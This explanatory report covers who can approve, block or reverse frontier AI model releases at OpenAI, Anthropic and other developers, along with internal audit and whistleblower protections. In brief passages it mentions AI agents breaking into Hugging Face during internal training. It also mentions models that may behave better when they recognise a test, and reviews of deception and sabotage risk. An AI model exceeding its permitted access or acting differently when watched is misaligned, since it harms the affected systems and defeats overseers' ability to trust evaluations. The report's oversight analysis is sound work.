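Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding purpose. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors in Oakland took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors didn't get past the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

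The verdict in Musk's suit against OpenAI settled almost nothing about whether anyone can hold a company to its founding purpose, because the jurors didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also never reached the questions of whether Microsoft had aided a breach and whether Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. The attorneys general weren't parties to the case, so the verdict doesn't directly limit what they can do.

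Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is to sue over a purpose that erodes gradually. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years, so his suit, filed in August 2024, could reach back only to about August 2021. The jurors presumably thought that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue before then, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The time to sue may run out before a founder has a clear breach to point to.

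### One model under three purposes

This hypothetical example shows how much difference a mission's wording can make. A new model would earn its developer $4 billion a year and save about 200 lives a year through better medical diagnosis. The company's safety threshold is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and its safety team estimates this model's risk at 3 in 10,000. Three more months of work on safeguards would lower that risk to 0.9 in 10,000.

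If a company's stated purpose is vague and its directors must balance it against other interests, they may release the model now or wait, and they can openly cite the $4 billion. A court would probably uphold either choice if the directors had studied the team's report and had no conflict of interest. This leaves aside any separate law that penalises a developer for breaking its own safety policy.

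If the company's purpose ranks the mission first, the directors have to ignore the shareholders' gain and ask what would be best for humanity. The answer depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. Waiting three months means about 50 fewer lives saved. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, releasing now adds less than one expected death over those months, so release looks better. Waiting looks better if it would kill a million, because releasing now then adds 75 expected deaths. The directors are unlikely to have good evidence about which figure is closer, so they could disagree even if none of them cared about profit.

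A numerical rule in the certificate, forbidding release at a risk above 1 in 10,000, would make them wait in both cases. They would only have to agree on the estimate, so the commercial pressure would shift to that estimate. The rule would also allow a model at 0.9 in 10,000 but block one at 1.1 in 10,000, although no test is likely to be precise enough to tell them apart.

| Purpose | Can directors count the $4 billion? | Must they wait? | Where they can still disagree |
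|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, with balancing | Yes | No | Nearly everything, including how much money matters |
| Mission ranked first | Not as a gain for shareholders | Only if they think waiting is better for humanity | The size and likelihood of the benefits and harms |
| Numerical rule | No | Yes, until the estimate falls below the limit | The estimate |

OpenAI's memorandum belongs in the middle row. The committee can demand more safeguards even when a model passes the company's thresholds, but the memorandum does not forbid releasing a model that fails them.

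### The case for vague wording

A vague mission has advantages when nobody knows what the technology will look like in ten years. OpenAI's 2016 promise to share its plans and capabilities openly was clear, but it later became unsuitable. Had it stayed in force, the company might have had to publish details that would help people misuse its models. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2025 for removing the caps on investors' profits, saying they suited a world with one dominant AGI project better than a world with many. In one case in the example above, following the numerical rule would also lead to more deaths.

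The trouble with this defence is that the company decides when a commitment is out of date, and often gains from that decision. Most of the changes to OpenAI's tax returns removed a constraint. The main exception, the addition of "safely", lasted for two returns.

A promise that looks precise can also be vague about when it applies. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, so it could keep the promise without ever having to act on it.

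A reasonable compromise would be to put the ranking in the certificate, where it is hard to change, and the numbers in a safety policy, where engineers can correct them. The numbers would need some protection, since a company can drop an inconvenient commitment from a policy, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause. If the company had to notify an outside body in advance and publish its reasons, it would at least find such changes harder to justify afterward.

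### From wording to conduct

Reading legal texts closely can expose a weakness before it does damage. In their letter of May 2025, while OpenAI was still planning its new company, the campaigners pointed out that the plan did not give the mission priority, and the final agreement restored part of that priority. But outsiders can't read all the relevant texts, because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law requires companies to disclose so little.

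Not For Private Gain (2026) ran into this limit when it checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general against public evidence. It rated five as plainly met. Four of those concern the location of OpenAI's headquarters, the nonprofit's shareholder rights, the unchanged mission and the publication of the Charter, which outsiders can verify without knowing how anyone made a decision. It could only presume compliance with eight more. It rated the priority clause "potentially noncompliant". The provision is in the certificate, but the Hugging Face breach and other incidents made the campaigners doubt that directors were following it. The campaigners are critics of the company, and such incidents don't prove that anyone put profit first, which would take a record of what the directors discussed.

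The most useful evidence about conduct came from Musk's failed lawsuit. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. At the trial, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, supports Weissman's view. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, Taylor said that the commercial company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

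## Who can stop a model release at each company

Taylor's description is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI Foundation's formal powers, which include choosing the commercial company's directors and halting a release. Anthropic divides similar powers among a trust, its founders and a seven-seat board. At both companies, different people hold the powers to release a model, to block or reverse the release, and to dismiss whoever decided on it. An overseer who can only dismiss people may be unable to act before the model is released.

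### The Foundation and the two OpenAI boards

The Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company through a special class of stock, Class N. Under the company's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation keeps that stock. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call this power "sole", and Not For Private Gain calls it a "non-exclusive right to fire". Someone else, presumably the other shareholders, may therefore be able to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, although only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

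The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the business, change its governance guidelines or create new shares with voting rights over directors. These rights make it hard for investors to take control, but they don't cover model launches. If the Foundation had no other powers, it could stop a launch only by persuading or replacing directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive.

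The Foundation's board would find it awkward to replace the commercial board's directors because most of its members would be voting on their own seats. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year under the memorandum, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the commercial board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes, so the two directors who sit only on that board would need four votes from those who sit on both.

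The attorneys general saw this problem and asked for a modest remedy. The Delaware Department of Justice required OpenAI to have at least two nonprofit directors who didn't sit on the commercial board within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI met that condition on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. California's wording differs slightly and calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the safety committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano wasn't a director when OpenAI signed, so a strict reader might say that an existing director should have left the commercial board instead. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts the appointment as enough, though it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

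That judgement seems fair. Two months before Christiano arrived, OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company that is an important enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. *OpenAI Report Card* lists other outside interests, including the shares that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. The memorandum requires a majority of the commercial board to be independent, but that board decides which of its members qualify.

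One advantage of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards see the commercial company's papers and hear from its managers, while a fully separate nonprofit board might know much less. To limit the conflict, the memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each board. Outside lawyers and the commercial company's own chief compliance officer give the training.

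The arrangement also depends on the Foundation wanting to keep it, since its board can give up the Class N stock. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after the listing.

### How OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release

OpenAI's chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a launch. The SSC is the only body outside management at OpenAI or Anthropic with a publicly documented power to stop a particular release.

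The memorandum describes this power in two ways. Under one paragraph, a contract between the Foundation and the company will give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Another gives the committee authority to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model. If the committee were late, divided or unaware that a launch was coming, the company could release the model under the power to halt, but not under the right of approval, which requires the committee to agree first.

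The contract that would settle the question is unpublished. The memorandum adds that the approval right should be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but that practice isn't public either. The best clue is the trial testimony of Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. He mentioned requests for data "prior to final review", which suggests that the committee normally reviews a model before launch and so has something close to a right of approval. But he also described the two formal delays as requests. He testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, so it had apparently not needed to test whether its requests were binding by then.

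It is also unclear what the committee can do before a release. According to the memorandum, the 2024 board resolution gives the committee authority over "model development and deployment", which would include training. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal training and evaluation, when OpenAI had no release to halt. The committee could perhaps have demanded a pause in training as a safeguard, but the text doesn't clearly give it that power.

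A chief executive who released a model over the committee's objection would presumably put the company in breach of its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could sue or replace the directors, but either step would need the support of its board, and most of that board's members also sit on the company's board. California's attorney general could go to court over the memorandum. All of these remedies would probably take longer than a launch. A late objection would still be useful because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but withdrawal wouldn't undo what people had already done with the model.

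The committee's authority is also less secure than a clause in the company's certificate, because it comes partly from a resolution of the nonprofit's board, which the board can normally amend. The Foundation must warn California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and Delaware's attorney general before significant changes in corporate governance, but neither official has a veto under these terms. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI hadn't updated the Preparedness Framework since before the restructuring, so the release procedure in it didn't reflect the committee's power to require safeguards.

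### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the commercial one. The memorandum lets him attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees, and entitles him to the information the board regularly receives, plus anything else it is given about AI safety and security. Christiano also serves on the safety committee and, according to Stokel-Walker, is a non-voting observer of the commercial board. Both can therefore hear the commercial board discuss a launch but can't vote on it there, so they have to act through the Foundation.

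All the committee's members are part-time directors, and all except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the commercial board. Committee members must consider only the mission, but those who sit on both may have approved a budget the previous week based on the model launching on time.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave blunt reasons for taking the seat. His subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI were 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. These views seem to make him more likely than most directors to vote for a halt, but he has only one vote, and OpenAI hasn't published how many votes the committee needs. He also wrote that his joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders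 should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

It is unclear whether Christiano kept a government post. He joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Bloomberg called him a US AI adviser in a headline about his appointment to the Foundation's board. His statement doesn't mention a government role. If he still has one, he might have to step aside from some government decisions about OpenAI or some OpenAI decisions about government work.

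### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, divides control by giving different rights to different classes of shares. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, sets out these rights. Reports on the amended prospectus and on the first day of trading in November describe the same basic division of votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
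|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | General matters, at one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors, a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
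| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares carry control at OpenAI, but at Anthropic they remove the votes of investors who might otherwise have a lot of influence. thezvi names Google and Amazon among the Anthropic holders. Each has a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

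The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to cast it, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote. Four founders can therefore outvote the other three and every public investor combined. Each founder also has ordinary shares worth about 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to a later Financial Express article. If all seven agree, they control about 61 percent of the vote.

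These votes decide shareholder proposals and elect the directors the trust doesn't choose, but they don't directly approve or block a model. The founders' influence over a release comes mainly from their jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board.

Class E gives votes to other employees, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. This reduces the worry that employees will vote to enrich themselves, though someone who has pledged shares to a cause still has a reason to want them to be valuable.

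### Does the trust really control four seats?

Stokel-Walker and The Tech Portal both report that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust's majority looks less secure in a more detailed account, Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which says that the trust elects three directors by itself and other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

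Head Topics retells other outlets' news, which makes it a weak source on its own. But thezvi, who read the prospectus, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier", and the prospectus states only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would usually keep an executive off that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust's formal control thus allows a founder to help decide who fills the trust's fourth seat.

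The trust can't dismiss the chief executive either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus, so the trust would have to act through the board. It can be sure of appointing only three of the seven directors, and those three owe their duties to the company and don't have to vote as the trustees wish.

The trust was also slow to gain a board majority. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect most of the board within four years of a 2023 funding round. Kingston, a business ethics professor writing on an online forum, quotes the company's April 2026 announcement that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, had given the trust's appointees a majority. Jay Kreps, another director, resigned the next month, so the trust's appointees had been a majority for only about a month before they became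 three of six directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the trust's fourth seat still vacant on October 7.

The trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms. This protects them from shareholders, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

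Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to leave the decision on a dangerous release to the board. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in October 2024 left that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead, but the policy gave neither body a veto. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. The board now also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee may well influence releases, but Anthropic hasn't publicly given it the power to halt them, which OpenAI's committee has.

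### A board split three to three

In early October, Anthropic's board had six directors, and one of the trust's seats was vacant. The trust had appointed Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Suppose that Anthropic's safety staff wanted to hold a model back for three months, management disagreed, and the question reached the board. If the trust's appointees voted to delay and the other three voted to release, the board would be tied.

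Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided and the model would have been released. loops notes that he could break a tie only if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. His stake was worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, but owning shares probably wouldn't have disqualified him. The trust could have prevented this result by filling its vacant seat in time.

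It isn't clear whether the chief executive can still break ties after the listing. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before it sold shares, and Head Topics mentions only that the seventh director may have a tie-breaking vote. If the chief executive no longer breaks ties, a tied motion would normally fail, and the effect would depend on what the motion proposed.

| Situation | What happens to the model |
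|---|---|
| Seat vacant, chief executive breaks ties | He releases it |
| Seat vacant, no tie-break, and the motion is to delay | The motion fails, and management may release it |
| Seat vacant, no tie-break, and a release needs the board's approval | It stays inside the company |
| Seat filled | The seventh director decides |

Frazier found no rule sending such decisions to the board, so the second row seems more likely than the third. A vacancy would then help whoever favours release. If the account of the seventh seat is right, a nominating committee under the founders' influence could reject candidates who seemed likely to vote for delay, and the trust could refuse to nominate anyone else, in which case the company would release the model during the dispute.

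This is a reason to settle the default before a dispute begins. If a release needed a majority of the full board, the same vacancy would favor caution instead. But three directors could also block a safe and useful model by doing nothing, so the company might want to combine this rule with a deadline for filling seats.

### Overruling the trust

According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. NPR reports that all seven co-founders together with a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve it. These may be different rules. If the founders' 50.1 percent counted toward the shareholder majority, they could dissolve the trust without the employees. thezvi's reading makes more sense if the founders' share doesn't count, or if Class E votes separately. The only support for thezvi's reading on the prospectus cover is that Class E gets a vote on unspecified "limited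 matters".

In the earlier charter, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's shares into ordinary ones required the trust's own consent. The power to dissolve the trust therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which was private.

If dissolving the trust does require all seven founders to agree, any one of them could save it by refusing. This protects the trust when the founders are divided, but not when they all see the trustees as an obstacle. Dissolution would also be a clumsy way to settle a disagreement about one model, since the founders could get their way more quietly through the seventh seat.

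The founders' power will end when enough co-founders have left, because their Class F share then lapses, according to both thezvi and The Standard. Neither says how many departures that takes. thezvi expects it to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world, and adds that the employees' class expires at the same time. The trust would then have far more control over the company, and the people best able to overrule it would have left.

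At that point, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. An outsider trying to take over would normally need two elections to win a majority of the seven seats. The trust might face a similar delay in replacing its own directors, unless it keeps its right to remove them between elections. Anthropic has also planned for losing the trust. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

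### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large developers rely more on ordinary company structures. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, while Meta and Microsoft develop models within the main company. None of the four has a nonprofit parent or a trust that elects its directors. Their published safety policies mostly describe which executives or internal groups review a model, and their boards' power to intervene comes from general company law.

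The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed general release of a model with certain dangerous abilities only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted the argument that it was safe. That body could block a release, but it could be an internal council that answers to management. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of parent company Alphabet, hold slightly more than half of its shareholder votes and can replace its directors.

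Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of the votes, so nobody at the company can overrule him for long. Ordinary shareholders have had little success pressing safety concerns. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting activists who raised the matter at its annual meetings. Meta has also published the weights of some models, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, and it can't reverse a release of that kind.

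xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 planned to give individual risks an "owner" responsible for reducing them. Such an owner might slow a release but would work under Elon Musk, who is chief executive of SpaceX and whose power there, according to The Straits Times, the June listing concentrated further. Anthropic's founders at least have to win a vote among seven people.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 was the most specific about who made the final decision. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decided whether to deploy models with high-risk abilities. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so no one person can reverse its board's decision to dismiss a chief executive. Its directors have more freedom in this respect than Meta's or xAI's, but its ordinary corporate structure gives them no special duty to use that freedom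 for public safety. Developers often revise these policies, so the current versions may assign the decisions differently.

### What the unpublished agreements could change

The most important terms at OpenAI and Anthropic are in contracts that the public hasn't been able to examine. At OpenAI, the missing details include the committee's voting rule and whether its approval right lapses if it doesn't respond in time. An approval right that expired after 48 hours would be little stronger than a power to halt a release. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments, so at least one outside official can check the terms.

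When loops wrote in October, Anthropic had published neither its trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement. The voting agreement appears to bind the trust, and loops suggests it might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in a certain way. If it does, the trust has less freedom than its share class implies. Other undisclosed terms could make the trust stronger. According to a Wall Street Journal article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can block important decisions. In the charter, loops found a weaker power, the right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could use that notice to alert their directors, but it wouldn't by itself let them block the action.

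These gaps make comparisons between the two companies uncertain. OpenAI's committee looks stronger on halting a release, because the memorandum names that power. Anthropic's trust looks better separated from the company, because its trustees hold no financial stake and don't sit on the commercial board. Either judgement could change if the contracts contain an exception, a deadline or an override.

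The table below gives the best reading of the public record. For the last four companies listed, the powers to reverse a release and remove people come mostly from ordinary company law.

| Company | Who may release | Who may block | Who may reverse | Who may remove the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | Safety and Security Committee | The committee or the board | Commercial board dismisses the chief executive; Foundation appoints and can remove that board |
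| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2024 policy; no explicit rule found in the prospectus | A board majority; the trust only through directors it elects | A board majority | Board dismisses the chief executive; trust can remove three directors alone and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent; founders' votes decide the other three seats |
| Google DeepMind | Management, after an internal governance body accepts the safety case (2025 policy) | That body, or Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's board, which its two founders can replace |
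| Meta | A leadership team (2025 policy) | The same team, Zuckerberg or the board | The same people, unless Meta has published the weights | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| xAI | Management under Musk; the final approver is unclear | Musk or SpaceX's board | Musk or SpaceX's board | SpaceX's board, subject to Musk's voting power |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates (2025 policy) | The same executives, the chief executive or the board | The chief executive or the board | The board, which shareholders elect without a controlling owner |

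## Getting reliable information to the board

A committee can use its power to halt a release only if it gets the relevant facts in time. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have an incentive to report good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of the information they need to judge a risk. Directors are even further removed from that information. Proposals to keep them better informed rely mainly on internal auditors, employees who can safely report problems, and, more recently, AI tools that search the company's records.

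### The three lines model

Many companies organise this work around the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body. The first line is the operating teams, who take risks in their work and are responsible for managing them. At a frontier developer, these are the people who train and release models. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and security, who advise the operating teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks how well the other two are working.

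Schuett distinguishes the second and third lines by what their leaders tell the board. The chief risk officer, who leads the second line, reports how large the company's risks are, and the chief audit executive, who leads the third, reports how reliable that assessment is. For example, if the risk officer reported that a model was unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, the audit executive might add that the testers had tried each question only once.

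The IIA revised the Three Lines Model in July 2026. IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* (2026) describes the board as the primary audience for the new version. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the three lines and expands the guidance on independence and coordination. Auditors may give advice as well as check controls, but they may not take over management's decisions. An internal audit team could therefore warn the board about a release but not stop it, so the board would still have to act.

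One criticism of the model is that it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. Suppose a test for hacking ability is badly designed. The release team assumes the safety team would have objected, the safety team thinks the design was the release team's job, and the auditors confirm that both teams followed the procedure. Safety teams at AI developers are especially hard to place in the model because the same people may build a safeguard (first-line work) and judge whether it is good enough (second-line work).

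Schuett acknowledges that the model has critics and that companies often apply it poorly. Directors may also get so many separate reports that they suffer "assurance fatigue". Schuett wants the chief audit executive to coordinate everyone who checks the company's controls, so that they find gaps and combine their reports where possible. Campos and colleagues propose giving each risk a named owner, which seems to answer the criticism more directly, because a combined report can still leave nobody responsible for fixing the problems it describes.

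### What auditors could check at a developer

Schuett would have auditors start with the company's safety evaluations, which can mislead directors in several ways. The company may never have tested for a particular ability, or its laboratory results may be a poor guide to real use. The people who run the tests often also build the model and want to release it. Most tests show what a model does but not why, so testers could misjudge a model that recognised a test and behaved better during it.

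He suggests that auditors compare the company's list of evaluations with those of other developers and sit in on the discussions where staff interpret the results. They could also hire outside hackers to probe the company's security. Auditors with enough technical skill could even test a model for deception themselves, but this is a research problem, and few are likely to have that skill.

Checking whether the company follows its own safety framework suits auditors better. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed them to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether staff based that conclusion on the evidence.

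OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit would probably have found flaws that delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such delays can be in a company's interest, and cites the roughly $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Bard's mistakes embarrassed Alphabet immediately, but a weakness in a biological weapons test might never become public.

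Finding the right people may be harder than accepting the delay. Schuett found few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and recommends training some AI experts in internal audit and some auditors in AI. Stock exchange rules won't solve this shortage. Campos and colleagues note that the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal audit, but auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so a developer could comply with a team that never examines model evaluations.

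### Choices in designing an audit function

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* turns Schuett's proposal into four practical choices. It leans towards one combination of options but leaves the decision to each company.

| Choice | Main options | What it leans towards | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, the systems around them, or governance | All three, in a planned sequence | High total cost |
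| Staffing | In-house, shared or outsourced | An internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists | Coordination, and unclear ownership of findings |
| Frequency | Yearly, more often, on demand or continuous | Yearly for stable areas, more often for fast-changing ones, with automated checks where possible | Disruption to safety and engineering teams |
| Access | From organisation charts to model weights | Whatever the audit needs, with tighter controls on more sensitive material | Security risk |

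The case for a broad audit scope is that each level of audit misses something important. An audit of a model can check whether its filters block dangerous answers, but the result may go out of date when someone finds a new way around them. An audit of the surrounding systems can check whether staff would detect and contain misuse, but it can't measure how often misuse succeeds. Governance audits, which check who made a decision and with what information, are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but they can be falsely reassuring. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, yet it hadn't patched known vulnerabilities.

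The staffing choice trades independence against secrecy. Employees know the systems and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". An outside firm appears more independent, though it may also want to sell the company consulting services. It also needs sensitive data to do the job well. Under the shared arrangement, the internal chief audit executive controls the audit plan and decides what outside specialists may see.

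METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a precedent for this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence itself. This kept the material secure but left METR dependent on the company's account, which is the problem outside reviewers are supposed to solve. The specialists' access therefore limits how well the shared arrangement can work.

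Deciding how often to audit AI developers is difficult because they change so quickly. In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A yearly audit of a model could describe one that the company has already replaced three times. Even a rapid, unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks, or about half the time between releases. Reviewing the audit plan every quarter takes much less work than running more audits, and at least directs the auditors to the current risks.

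Auditors can conclude less when their access is limited. They can confirm that a control exists on paper from policies and organisation charts alone, but they need interviews, incident records and sometimes technical logs to find out whether it works. For the most sensitive material, a company can provide a "clean room", a closed computer environment from which nothing can be copied, or limit the time and number of queries. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, restricted access to the hidden reasoning of two models. If the company refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only "limited assurance", so that directors can ask why management refused.

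### An audit of what the board saw

Suppose a developer has made five major releases in 18 months, and its board asks whether directors received the safety evaluation results before each release. These numbers are invented.

The auditors list 120 results from tests for dangerous abilities. They examine all 14 that crossed or came close to a warning threshold, plus a random sample of 26 from the other 106. For each of these 40 results, they collect the raw test log, the testers' report, the board committee's papers and minutes, and the record of the release.

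A result passes if it appeared in the committee's papers before the release, with the same figure and caveats as in the testers' report. The auditors also compare digital fingerprints of the model files to confirm that the company released the version it had tested.

All 26 routine results pass, but only nine of the 14 serious ones do. Of the other five, two reached the committee after the release, and three arrived in time but without the testers' warning that they had made few attempts, so the scores might be too low. Interviews suggest that nobody was hiding anything. The deadline for board papers fell ten days before each release, while testing continued until the last few days, and the staff who summarised the results had only one page.

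| Part of the audit report | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Risk rating | High |
| Finding | Five of 14 serious results reached directors late or without an important caveat |
| Impact | The committee may have allowed a release on the basis of an outdated or overconfident account |
| Recommendation | No release until the committee's secretary confirms receipt of every serious result, with the testers' own caveats attached |
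| Management's response | Agreed, with a new release checklist by the end of the next quarter |
| Owner | Head of the release process |

The auditors repeat the test on the next two releases before they close the finding. If management misses the deadline or stops cooperating, the chief audit executive tells the board committee directly.

The clean result for the routine tests doesn't rule out reporting failures. If ten of the 106 had failed to reach the board properly, a random sample of 26 would still miss all ten about one time in 20. The audit also doesn't check the quality of the evaluations. A badly designed test would pass if its result arrived on time, and as the earlier calculation of a warning's path showed, better routes to the board can't help with a hazard that nobody detected. The company would need to audit the evaluations themselves to find that problem.

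### Protecting employees who report problems

Auditors depend heavily on records, but an employee may know about a problem that nobody wrote down. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives some employees of frontier developers a protected way to report such problems. Its strongest duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI as a large developer based on public information, though others have probably met the definition since.

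According to the text published by FindLaw, a large developer must let "covered employees" report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law anonymously. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

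The law also bans retaliation. An employee who sues must show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

Several gaps could discourage people from using these rights. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI finds it unclear how many people this includes. Other employees can report a breach of the law, such as a misleading statement about the company's safety framework, but not a danger that breaks no law. Contractors have no protection under SB 53, even though developers often hire them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from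 an earlier draft, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

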